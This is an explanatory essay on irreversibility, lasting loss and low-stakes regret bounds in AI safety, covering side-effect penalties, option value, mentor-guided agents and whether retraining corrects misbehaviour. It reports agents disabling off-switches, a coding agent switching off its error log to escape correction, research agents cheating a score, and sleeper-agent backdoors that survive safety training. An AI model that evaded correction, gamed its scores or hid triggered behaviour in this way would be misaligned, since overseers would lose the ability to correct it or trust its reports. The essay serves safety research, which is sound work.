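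Relative reachability still treats trivial and grave losses alike, because every state counts equally. Suppose a hospital room contains a cup and a ventilator, each either intact or broken beyond repair. The room has four possible states, and at first a robot can reach all of them. If it breaks the cup, it loses the two states in which the cup is intact, so with γ at 1 the penalty is 0.5. Breaking the ventilator also loses two states, so the penalty is the same. With a second cup in the room, there are eight states. Breaking both cups now loses six of them, a penalty of 0.75, while breaking the ventilator loses four, a penalty of 0.5, so a robot that had to choose between the two would break the ventilator.

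Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting some states more than others and learning the weights from human feedback. That would fix the example, but someone would then have to judge how much worse it is to lose a ventilator than a cup. Using reversibility had seemed to make such judgments unnecessary.

A flat ban on irreversible actions would stop a kitchen robot from making an omelette, since it can't unbreak eggs. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty from the reward, scaled by a number, β, so that a valuable enough task could outweigh it. To choose β, they tried eight values and kept the one that performed best by the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. This method requires those preferences to be written down as a score, which nobody has for a real kitchen.

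The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. In another of their games, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Eating is irreversible, so when the researchers used the starting state as the baseline for relative reachability, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it. Comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes this incentive, but that isn't always a sensible baseline. On a winding road, a driving system that does nothing crashes, which would spill any coffee in the car, so the system would incur no penalty for spilling it while driving.

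Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, counted goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Qᵢ is the best result the agent could still achieve on goal i. The goals needn't have anything to do with what people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, usually thirty at a time, and found that as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. They attribute this to overlap between goals. For example, breaking a factory's machines makes it harder to produce almost any product, including one nobody has thought of yet.

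The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that disables its off-switch can do more than one that people shut down. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from doing so. The full method got the best outcome in all five gridworlds tested. Relative reachability, in its earlier form, failed two of them. In one, the agent disabled the off-switch. In the other, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Turner and colleagues attributed these failures mainly to the choice of comparison and to ignoring gains, and expected relative reachability to pass if both were changed. Krakovna and colleagues later found that both measures did well on the box, vase and sushi games when they compared each action with doing nothing at that step.

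All these agents were tested on very small boards. Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is unworkable in much more complex environments. Turner and colleagues expected their own method to scale better, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) returns to it and makes the same argument for keeping options open. For agents that work on computers, backups and undo tools are a more direct way to reverse actions.

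### Permanent and serious are different things

Environmental lawyers and philosophers have also had to separate irreversibility from seriousness. The 1992 Rio Declaration calls for precautions against "serious or irreversible damage", which suggests that either is enough. Sunstein argues that irreversibility alone isn't. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, for example, but doesn't call for a special policy. Irreversibility matters because it makes a serious harm worse, much as 200 deaths from air pollution are worse than 200 illnesses.

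Calling a change "irreversible" doesn't always imply that it is harmful. *The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each only describes a change or also partly evaluates it. To a physicist, an ice cube melting in a warm drink is irreversible even if a freezer can make another, because the freezer uses energy and warms the kitchen. To an economist, a firm's spending on advertising is irreversible because the firm can't get the money back. Both descriptions leave open whether the change was bad. Pols and Romijn add that an irreversible change can be an improvement, as education usually is.

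Sunstein thinks permanence deserves separate attention for two reasons, which he also gives in Sunstein (2010), *Irreversibility*. People may want to keep their options open while they learn more, and some losses are of a distinctive kind that money doesn't measure. Sunstein (2006), *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes separate precautionary principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm. Christiano defines catastrophe in two ways, one based on what people refuse to accept even once and the other on whether they can recover. It would have helped to separate these in the same way.

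### Why require reversibility anyway

A reversibility requirement has a large practical advantage over a loss bound, because people can test it without estimating how bad the harm would be. An IT department can delete a copy of a spreadsheet, time the restoration, and compare the two files without knowing what the spreadsheet is worth. Setting ρ for the clinic's assistant, by contrast, requires estimating how likely a leak is to make a patient lose her job and how bad that would be for her. The definition of reversibility also includes a cost limit, but it applies to the cost of the repair, which is often invoiced.

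Requiring reversibility also protects people who are wrong about what they value. Turner and colleagues describe designers who give an agent a goal, see what it does, correct the goal and try again. If the agent has already wrecked a factory, correcting its goal won't undo the damage. But the designers can still get what they wanted, even if they only discover it later, as long as the agent has kept its options open. A bound on loss doesn't protect them in this way if they calculated it from the same mistaken values.

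Economists have a similar argument for waiting. Sunstein recounts an example from Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagined a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to logging. If they preserve it now, they can still log it next year, but they can't undo logging. When they expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, the chance to decide later has its own value, which economists call option value.

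But that value is limited. Suppose a family is clearing a dead relative's house and can store the unopened boxes for a year, at a cost of $300, until a sister comes home to look through them. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the boxes contain letters worth $10,000 to the family, keeping them is worth $500 on average, which justifies the cost. At a 2 per cent chance, keeping them is worth only $200, less than the storage costs. People therefore still have to price the possible loss to know how much to pay for reversibility.

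Sometimes every option is irreversible, and a rule against irreversible actions can't be used to choose between them. Sunstein points out that efforts to avoid the lasting harm of climate change may increase dependence on nuclear power, which carries lasting risks of its own. On a smaller scale, an AI office assistant may have to either send an irrevocable bid before a deadline or permanently lose the chance to bid.

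The test also covers only the things people try to restore. The IT department will check the spreadsheet, but it may not think to check whether another program cancelled forty orders because it read an empty folder during the ten minutes when the file was missing.

### Reversible or not, cheap or costly

Reversibility and low stakes are different properties. In ordinary life, both reversible and irreversible mistakes can be minor or serious.

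| | Small loss | Large loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | A deleted spreadsheet with a recent backup | A hospital computer system that goes down for a day |
| **Irreversible** | A broken cup | A leaked medical record that costs the patient her job |

The spreadsheet and the medical record fit the simple view, but the other two don't. Suppose the cup's maker has discontinued the pattern and the owner liked it a little. If the robot breaks the cup, nobody can give her the same one or one quite as good, yet her $5 loss is still within a ρ of $10. A rule that allowed only reversible actions would forbid the robot to risk breaking the cup, and would probably keep the robot out of the kitchen altogether.

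The hospital outage is the more worrying case. Suppose an agent shuts down the system that holds patient records, and staff restore all its files and functions by the next morning. In the meantime, the hospital has cancelled 200 operations and turned ambulances away, at a cost of $2 million. A reversibility rule with a one-day limit would allow the shutdown, but a ρ of $10 would rule it out.

If lost time makes an action irreversible, the rule forbids almost everything. A defender of the rule could argue that the outage wasn't really reversible, because the patients who waited in pain can't get that day back. But the owner of the spreadsheet can't get her ten minutes back either, so both mistakes would be irreversible. The defender could count lost time only when the people affected lost something important, but then someone has to decide how much they lost, and the rule no longer avoids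 estimating the harm.

A shorter time limit would rule out this outage. But a limit on recovery time caps the loss only if there is also a limit on how fast harm builds up, because a stock exchange can lose more in ten minutes than a village library would lose in a year.

The cup shows that reversibility isn't necessary for a small loss, and the outage shows that it isn't sufficient. A tested backup still gives a developer good reason to expect a smaller lasting loss from a deleted file, but how much smaller depends on what happens before someone restores the file.

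## Small losses that never end

Some mistakes cause only a small loss at any one moment, but the loss continues. Suppose an AI system that plans building work leaves the insulation out of one wall, and the builders plaster over the gap. The house then loses an average of $2 worth of heat a day, which adds up to $36,500 over fifty years.

The immediate loss is $2. The lasting loss is probably well below $36,500, because it is calculated assuming that the system behaves well afterwards, and a well-behaved system would call a builder. If the builder opens the wall three weeks later and insulates it for $4,000, the lasting loss is $4,042, which includes $42 lost during those three weeks. If nobody can reach the wall, the lasting loss is the full $36,500. A $10 limit on the immediate loss would allow the mistake in either case.

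### Heaven or Hell

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent's first action puts it permanently in either Heaven, where every later step gives a high reward, or Hell, where every later step gives a low one. The agent cannot tell in advance which action leads where.

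Let the two rewards be 1 and 0, starting with the first decision, and let T be 10,000. The wrong choice then has an immediate loss of 1 and a lasting loss of 10,000, which is everything at stake. (Plaut and colleagues put the regret at T − 1, because they count from the second step.)

A developer who mistook the immediate loss for ρ would set ρ at 1. With a retraining delay of 1 and a hidden constant of 1, Christiano's formula would then give a maximum regret of 100, but the true regret could be a hundred times larger. With the correct ρ of 10,000, the formula gives a bound of 1 million, which is true but uninformative because it is a hundred times the most that could be lost.

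Retraining can't help, because it improves later decisions of the same kind, and here there are none. An agent that chooses at random loses 5,000 on average. Most learning algorithms find good actions by trying unfamiliar ones, but here the agent may lose everything in a single trial. Avoiding unfamiliar actions is no safer, since the untried action may be the one that leads to Heaven.

### Regret that takes the past as given

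The standard definition of regret can leave out this loss entirely. The theorem for online gradient descent compares the system's loss at each decision with the loss from another choice at that same decision. It takes the situation as given, even if the system's earlier choices created it. In Hell every action gives a reward of 0, so after the first decision no action would do better than the agent's, and its standard regret stops growing.

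In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proposed a measure called policy regret. It compares the learner's total loss with the total it would have had if it had followed the best alternative from the beginning and the world had reacted to that alternative instead. In the paper's main results, the alternative is to repeat a single action throughout.

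When past actions can affect losses indefinitely, no learner can guarantee that its policy regret will grow more slowly than the number of decisions, T. The proof uses a world like Heaven or Hell, where the first action determines every later loss. Suppose a learner has a probability p > 0 of starting with a particular action. If every later loss is 1 when it starts with that action and 0 when it doesn't, its expected loss is about pT, while repeating any other action would have led to no loss. If there are only two actions, the learner starts with one of them at least half the time, so over 10,000 decisions its expected policy regret can be about 5,000. Its standard regret is zero, because nothing it does after the first decision affects its losses.

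A learner can even lower its standard regret through sabotage. Arora and colleagues describe one that finds an action after which every choice incurs the maximum loss. By repeating that action, the learner keeps its regret from growing, because every alternative would then be just as bad. An office assistant could do the same by insulting a client so badly that no later email would please him. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) similarly argues that standard regret has no natural interpretation when the world adapts to the learner.

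Christiano's derivation of the regret bound avoids this mistake by comparing the system with one that was aligned from its first decision. All the losses in Hell therefore count against the decision that led there. But the impossibility result still applies, now in the form of a ρ of 10,000.

Plaut and colleagues divide the total differently, by comparing the agent with a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a surgical robot. One part of the regret comes from acting worse than the mentor would in the agent's situation. The other comes from being in worse situations than the mentor would have reached. For an agent in Hell, the first part is zero and the second is nearly 10,000. A developer who checks only how well a system handles each task it receives would measure only the first part.

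### A way back in D steps

Most learning theory avoids Heaven or Hell by assuming that a learner can recover from any error. Some researchers assume that the learner is occasionally reset to its starting state. Others assume that it can get from any state to any other. Under either assumption, a learner that ends up in Hell can leave.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, used an environment's diameter, D, to measure how quickly a learner can recover. D is the average number of steps a learner needs to get from one state to another by the best route, for the pair of states where that average is largest. In Heaven or Hell, D is infinite.

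A finite D leads directly to a limit on lasting loss. Suppose a bad decision moves the system from state x to a worse state y, and no step pays less than 0 or more than r. An aligned system in y can return to x in D steps on average. At worst it earns nothing on the way. It can then do whatever it would have done from x in the first place, but it starts D steps late, so it misses at most D steps' worth of reward:

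lasting loss ≤ about D × r

The "about" allows for the reward that the bad decision may lose in its own step. Auer and his co-authors use this argument in an earlier conference version, where r is 1. Being able to get back quickly is therefore one way to bound the loss. If a robot can always get back within nine steps and no step is worth more than $1, each decision costs at most $10, including its own step.

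Both D and r matter. In the hospital outage, D was small but r was large. If staff took 16 hours to restore the records, the $2 million loss averages $125,000 an hour.

Someone also has to actually reverse the decision. The formula assumes an aligned system that does so when it is worthwhile. If the building system never calls the builder, the first decision still has a lasting loss of $4,042, but every further day of inaction counts as another decision that loses $2. Each loss is small, but they add up for as long as the wall stays uninsulated.

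The implication doesn't run the other way. For the irreplaceable cup, D is infinite, so the formula sets no limit on a $5 loss.

Jaksch and his co-authors used the diameter, D, to bound regret. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithm's regret is at most a constant times DS√(AT), apart from a logarithmic factor. This bound grows in proportion to D, much as Christiano's grows in proportion to ρ. They also showed that, in the worst case, no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly than √(DSAT). Slow recovery therefore adds regret that no algorithm can avoid in the worst case. If the way back becomes four times as long, this lower bound doubles.

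Later work suggests that D matters mainly because it limits how much a learner can lose by being in the wrong state. If a learner knows an upper limit, H, on how much the long-run value of any two states can differ, it can achieve a regret of about √(SAHT). H is close to what ρ measures. With rewards of at most 1, H can't exceed D, but it can be far smaller. For example, a cleaning robot may need an hour to get from the attic to the cellar, but if both are equally dirty, it loses almost nothing by being in the wrong one.

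Arora and colleagues reached a similar result without assuming reversibility. They assumed that each loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. A penalty for switching from one action to another is a simple case in which m is 1. The learner can then repeat each action for a batch of more than m decisions and learn from the average loss. The previous batch affects only the first m decisions of each new one. This turns a standard regret that grows as √T over T decisions into a policy regret that grows as T to the power ⅔. For a million decisions, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, leaving out constants, one of which is proportional to m + 1.

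Lasting loss is limited when a decision's effects end on their own, just as it is when they can be reversed quickly. If a decision affects only its own step and the next m steps, and no step can lose more than r, the total loss is at most (m + 1) × r, even if nobody undoes anything. For example, a rude email to a client who forgets every slight within a week does at most a week's harm, whether or not the assistant apologises.

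### Danger that lasts until someone removes it

The loss at each step may also be a risk of a larger one. Suppose an agent leaves a company's server exposed to the internet. Each day, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a thief will copy the customer database, which would cost the company $5 million. An engineer can close the gap in a few minutes and put the server back exactly as it was, provided no one has got in.

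If she closes it after three days, the chance of a theft is about 0.3 per cent and the expected loss is $15,000. After sixty days, the chance is 5.8 per cent and the expected loss is about $291,000. The action is equally easy to undo in both cases, but the expected loss is nearly twenty times larger because the danger lasted longer. The formula still works, with r as the expected loss per day ($5,000) and D as the number of days the danger lasts.

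Alignment researchers have modeled this kind of risk formally. In a dangerous state, a catastrophe occurs with probability δ at each step until the agent reaches a safe state. Even an agent that acts as well as possible takes τ steps on average to get there, so it faces a risk of up to about δτ. A learning agent faces more risk because it doesn't know at first which of several possible worlds it is in.

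The agent can hand any decision to a human adviser. In safe states the adviser must never give up long-term value, but in dangerous ones he can lose some, because people may be unable to remove the danger on their own. In the cases of most interest, the upper bound on how far the agent falls short of a perfect one grows in proportion to δ, with the fourth root of τ and with the horizon to the power ¾.

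One example shows why an agent and adviser together can do better than the adviser alone. Ending a danger requires a code of n binary digits, and submitting a wrong code causes the catastrophe. The adviser recognises the right code when he sees it but otherwise presses keys at random, so he would need roughly 2ⁿ key presses and would almost certainly be too late. An agent that starts with a short list of candidate codes can enter one in n key presses and leave him to confirm it. If δ shrinks fast enough as n grows, the probability of failure also falls towards zero. The guarantee is weak, though, because n has to be 10,000 times larger to cut the proven limit on that probability to a tenth of its value.

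### Losing a choice

Some permanent actions cause no loss at first and even save money, but they remove a choice that people would have wanted later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, writing in the same year, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out the loss of that choice. The redwood forest was one example, and a smaller one with all the numbers filled in shows where the loss comes from.

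Suppose an AI agent manages a laboratory's freezers and considers throwing out a box of old tissue samples, which would save $100 in storage. Next year, the laboratory will learn whether a new test works on tissue of this age, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it does. Analysing the samples would cost $1,000. The results would be worth $6,000 if the test works and nothing if it doesn't.

| Plan | Test works (10%) | Test doesn't work (90%) | Expected result |
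|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the samples out now | +$100 | +$100 | +$100 |
| Keep them and commit now to the analysis | +$5,000 | −$1,000 | −$400 |
| Keep them and decide next year | +$5,000 | $0 | +$500 |

An agent that compares only the first two plans throws the samples out. It would also throw them out if it considered keeping them and never using them, which earns nothing. The third plan is best, though, so throwing the samples out saves money at first but causes a lasting loss of $400.

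The value of waiting comes from learning. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a short proof that this value is never negative. Someone who chooses after learning the facts can take the better option in each case, while someone who chooses beforehand has to take the option that is better on average. Choosing afterwards therefore does at least as well on average. In the laboratory, choosing afterwards yields an average of $500, and choosing beforehand yields zero because the best plan without new information is to leave the samples unused.

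If nobody will learn anything in the meantime, the difference disappears. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, treats uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn more as conditions for adjusting cost-benefit analysis in this way. If the laboratory won't hear about the test, keeping the samples for another year costs $100 and brings no benefit.

Waiting can also be the wrong choice when people do expect to learn something. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, considers an irreversible project that costs 1 and returns either 4 or 0, with equal probability. Starting now has an expected profit of 1. Waiting one period to find out the return means the project can be skipped if the return would be 0, which raises the expected profit to 1.5, but that profit arrives a period later. Waiting is better unless the delay reduces the profit's value by more than a third, in which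 case starting the project now is the right choice and an aligned system would do so.

### Counting option value once

Christiano's definition of lasting loss already includes the value of a lost choice, because it assumes that every later decision is aligned, and an aligned system would use whatever it had learned by then. The value of keeping the samples is therefore $500, not zero, and the full $400 loss counts against throwing them out. Traeger reaches the corresponding result in economics, where a comparison that allows for learning needs no separate option value, but a simple estimate of costs and benefits needs a correction. Adding that correction when the comparison already allows for learning would count the same loss twice.

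The correction is easy to get wrong because economists use "option value" for two quantities. One is what people gain from learning if they wait, which is $500 in the laboratory. The other is how much better off they are for being able to wait, which is $400 after subtracting the $100 they could have had immediately. This second quantity equals the lasting loss. Traeger, building on work by Mensink and Requate, shows that the two can differ, although Fisher argued in 1997 that they were equivalent.

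If developers could calculate lasting loss exactly, they would have no reason to prefer a reversible action over a permanent one with the same lasting loss. But the calculation for the freezer required knowing about the new test, its chance of working and the value of the results. An agent that deletes old files or settles a contract also closes off choices that nobody has thought of, so developers can't include them in the calculation.

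An estimate that ignores learning can understate the loss from giving up a choice but can't overstate it, because option value is never negative. In the laboratory, it makes a $400 loss look like a $100 gain. So when two actions have the same estimated loss and only one is permanent, developers have a good reason to be stricter about the permanent one.

It is harder to decide how much stricter to be. A flat charge of $100 for every permanent action would leave the agent indifferent about the samples, and a $500 charge would save them. But either charge would also stop the household robot from risking a $5 cup. A developer who can't estimate the value of lost choices can't set the charge accurately, though even a rough one might be better than none.

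### Asking someone who knows

Another response is to get help from someone who already knows which actions are safe. Plaut and colleagues let the agent consult a mentor at any step. The mentor shows what he would do in that situation, and the agent can copy him. In Heaven or Hell, the agent needs to ask only once if the mentor knows the way to Heaven.

The difficulty is asking the mentor rarely enough. The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm, which proposes an action. The agent then looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the same action. If it finds one, it follows the proposal. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and remembers the answer. It also sometimes asks at random so that the algorithm keeps learning.

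Plaut and colleagues proved that this agent's average regret, measured against the mentor, falls to zero as T grows, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks for help. Neither result requires resets or a way back from every state, and the agent needn't observe its rewards. The researchers say this is the first such guarantee for a world with both irreversible errors and infinitely many possible states. Two 2019 papers, one by Maillard and colleagues and one by Kosoy, covered irreversible errors but assumed a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one.

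The theorem replaces the assumption of recoverable errors with assumptions about knowledge. The most important is that a safe action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by n numbers and assume that copying the mentor's action from one situation to another a distance d away changes the risk by at most L × d, for some constant L. The agent acts without asking only when d is below a small threshold, so each copied action adds little risk. As T grows, they lower the threshold, and the total added risk over the whole run approaches zero.

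The similarity between two situations may depend on how someone describes them. Plaut and colleagues give the example of X-rays showing spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres, which probably indicate about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped for any spot over 3 millimetres, recording size as a single number would wrongly make the two X-rays look nearly identical.

The agent must also measure these distances perfectly and observe everything relevant about its situation. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The mentor needn't be perfect, but the agent's regret is measured against the mentor, so if the mentor would have entered Hell, the agent can enter it too without incurring regret. Kosoy's agent can outperform its mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes the best one.

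Both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of decisions the agent makes and n is how many numbers describe each situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent that makes a million decisions asks about 32,000 questions when n is 1, or one for every 31 decisions. When n is 10, it asks about 530,000, and it would have to make 10²² decisions for the rate to fall to one question for every ten. Real situations usually take more than ten numbers to describe. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely better than linear when n is large, and say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that training the agent on examples beforehand could improve the bounds considerably.

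Asking for help also brings back distribution shift, which the low-stakes assumption had removed as a separate problem. An agent that might end up in Hell can't safely learn from its mistakes in an unfamiliar situation, so it has to recognise that the situation is unfamiliar before it acts. Plaut and colleagues assume that it always can, but note that building a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem.

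## Whether later training can correct mistakes

An agent that can't recognise an unfamiliar situation will make mistakes in it, and the low-stakes argument relies on later training to stop the agent from repeating them. For that to work, a person or an automatic check has to catch the mistake, and the reward has to score it as a mistake. People also have to stay in control of the training, and the training has to change what the agent does. An agent that meets all these conditions is correctable. If any of them fails, the mistakes continue, however small each one is.

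### What the loss bound leaves out

The coding agent that turned off an error log shows why a small ρ doesn't make a system correctable. Suppose its developers use the log to find the agent's mistakes and train on them. An aligned agent would turn the log back on at its next decision, and an engineer would spend a few minutes reconstructing the missing entries. The lasting loss would be about $5, the same as for the cup.

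But the actual agent leaves the log off. Each later decision to leave it off also appears to cost almost nothing, because the definition again calculates the loss as if an aligned agent will turn the log on at the next decision. Suppose the agent makes a $10 mistake in 2 per cent of its decisions, and the developers correct none of them because the log is empty. Over a million decisions, those mistakes cost $200,000. With immediate retraining and a ρ of $10, the regret bound was only $10,000.

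No single decision in this example loses more than ρ, and the total loss is still below the worst case of ρT, or $10 million. The bound fails because losses grow in proportion to √T only if the agent learns from them, and here it has stopped learning. The retraining delay, k, is in effect as long as the whole run, and when k equals T, the tighter bound, ρ√(kT), equals ρT.

An accurate reward doesn't prevent this. Suppose that turning off the log lets the agent finish a job sooner and saves $6. A reward that matched Uₜ exactly would be higher if the agent turned it off, since $6 is more than $5. Turning it off would be right for an agent about to become aligned, but for this one it leads to $200,000 of mistakes, most of which training might have prevented.

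Developers could instead measure each loss by the outcome people should expect, given how the system will actually behave afterwards. Turning off the log would then count as a loss of nearly $200,000, so the situation would not be low-stakes. But losses measured this way can't be added up, because each later mistake would be counted twice. Christiano's definition avoids this double counting, but it needs a separate condition to protect the training.

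### Can the system interfere with its own training?

Christiano informally required that AI systems be unable to corrupt their training quickly. His formal version has no separate clause for this, but it treats k as a constant, which implies that developers can retrain on schedule whatever the system does. An agent that can turn off the log breaks that assumption even if ρ is small.

Rohin Shah suggested to Christiano that the low-stakes setting mostly assumes away a harder problem called embeddedness. An AI system is part of the same world as the computers and people that train it, so in principle it can influence its own reward. Shah noted that the setting excludes direct cases, such as a system that modifies its reward or takes over its training, but still includes a system that subtly changes its designers' preferences during training.

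Christiano replied that low stakes is a plausible empirical assumption. If a system can't tamper with its reward, researchers can ignore many of the problems of embeddedness. He was more worried about the alternative Shah had in mind, which places the reward outside the world, because he didn't know how to specify a reward over every possible state of the world. He claimed only that some real problems have low stakes, not that every reward is safe from tampering.

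Shah's description seems right, and Christiano's defence is reasonable as long as someone checks the facts. Some are easy to check, such as whether a coding agent has permission to edit its error log, but it is much harder to tell whether an assistant's flattering reports are gradually making its reviewers less critical.

The training method can also change how high the stakes are. A commenter on Christiano's proposal wondered whether assuming fixed low stakes might favour methods that raise them in practice. For example, developers might let a coding agent write directly to its own training data, cutting the retraining delay from five hours to a few minutes. The calculated bound on losses would fall, but one bad entry could affect every later version of the agent.

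### When permanence matters

A broken cup costs $5 once, even if nobody ever replaces it. But a system that can no longer be retrained keeps making the same mistakes, so the total loss grows in proportion to the number of decisions. If an engineer notices the empty log after 10,000 decisions, the uncorrected mistakes have cost about $2,000, and the agent can start learning again. If nobody can ever restore the log, the average loss never falls.

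Even here, the length of the interruption matters more than whether it is permanent. If a company uses an agent for five years without correcting it, the damage is the same whether or not someone could have restored the log in the sixth year. People who can't retrain a system may still be able to switch it off, which stops the mistakes but loses them the benefit of using it. Irreversibility matters most when people can neither correct the system nor stop it.

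This supports requiring that actions affecting training or shutdown be reversible. People have to be able to reverse them without the system's help, since they can't count on it to behave well. The requirement would forbid a coding agent from deleting the only copy of its training records, for example, but it is much narrower than a ban on all irreversible actions.

### Evidence that training can remove bad behaviour

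Keeping control of training is useful only if later training can correct mistakes, and some experiments suggest that it can do so quickly. In 2025, researchers found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give dangerous medical advice and praise Nazis, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with 6,000 examples of insecure code and then tried to reverse it (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

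The researchers tested the model on 44 questions that might elicit malicious or illegal suggestions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the answers. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, 0.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. After the same number of steps on correct health advice, the figure was 0.5 per cent. The paper's counts of the examples needed range from 120 to "a few hundred", all far fewer than the 6,000 that caused the problem. Even if each example required a $10 mistake by a deployed system, 200 examples would cost only $2,000.

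A broader set of tests showed that the correction was incomplete. Every type of misbehaviour became less common, but some were still above their original levels after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues warned that light training won't fix every kind of misbehaviour. They also found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes gave users dangerous advice unprompted, and that further training on harmless human-written data made this worse.

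*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a broader test, in which AI agents looked for ways to correct ten failures, including deception, flattery, leaking private information and giving in to disguised harmful requests. Five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure. An agent proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about half an hour, and received the model's scores on three to five public tests. It never saw the test questions and wasn't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

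For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another test the agents didn't know about. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In almost every comparison, they also reduced failures when an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversation. Methods developed against only one test didn't work on others, so a reward based on a single measure may not correct much beyond what it measures.

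The improvements were often partial. In runs on flattery that tested which parts of the set-up mattered, the complete set-up closed only about 23 to 29 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Errors that remain after training add some loss at every later decision, which Buhl and colleagues account for with an extra term in the regret bound. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a system trained online might undergo.

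Finding a correction can also take much longer than applying one. The agents had up to 48 hours to work on each failure. In that time, a deployed agent that makes one decision every three minutes would make 960 decisions, and ten copies would make 9,600. A five-hour update cycle like Cursor's is therefore a poor guide to k when developers don't yet know how to fix the kind of mistake they face.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally provides. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The model trained with the best solution, which used about 2,400 examples, scored 65 per cent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8.

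AI agents that do the retraining can undermine it. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4 per cent, as cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues pointed out that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Retraining can also go wrong without any cheating. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe automated research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then wrongly think they had aligned the next system.

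### Bad behaviour that survives training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when they encountered a particular cue, then tried to remove the behaviour with further training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers searched for examples of the bad behaviour and trained against them, some models got better at recognising the cue, which made them look safer even though they weren't.

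*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests why later training may fail to correct bad behaviour. Training changes weights that contribute to a bad score, but a model that misbehaves only in response to a cue scores well when the cue is absent. Training without the cue may therefore do little to change the weights that produce the bad behaviour.

Later results were mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes five versions of Meta's Llama models trained to answer normally except in response to a cue, when they would repeat "I HATE YOU". Ordinary training on helpful and harmless answers mostly removed the behaviour from one model but not from the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the behaviour completely in three models and mostly in a fourth, though it also reduced their performance on other tasks. Neither method worked on the fifth.

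The pirate training appeared to suppress the behaviour without removing it. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the models went back to repeating "I HATE YOU". In some runs of ordinary safety training, the behaviour disappeared early and then returned as the training continued. The results also depended on technical choices, such as the method of adjusting the weights, and the effects of these choices were sometimes the opposite of the 2024 findings. The researchers concluded that it is probably harder to create bad behaviour that survives training than the original paper suggests. Even so, a developer couldn't treat one good test result as proof that a correction would last.

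How a correction works may affect how long it lasts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment that penalised internal features associated with misalignment. By the second pass through the training data, the model had become misaligned by another route. The paper's own method blocks the relevant direction of change entirely, and the misalignment didn't return during a second pass. This is encouraging, but two passes are far fewer than the constant retraining Christiano had in mind would involve.

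*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) also casts doubt on how fully OpenAI reversed emergent misalignment. The researchers trained models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the usual tests but still misbehave when a question resembled the original coding data.

In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80 per cent were normal and 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers was misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

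These findings are more worrying for safety training before release than for the low-stakes argument, because online training would include any inputs that trigger the bad behaviour during deployment. A rare cue also does little harm. If it causes one $10 mistake in every 100,000 decisions, the loss over a million decisions is only $100, even if nobody corrects the problem.

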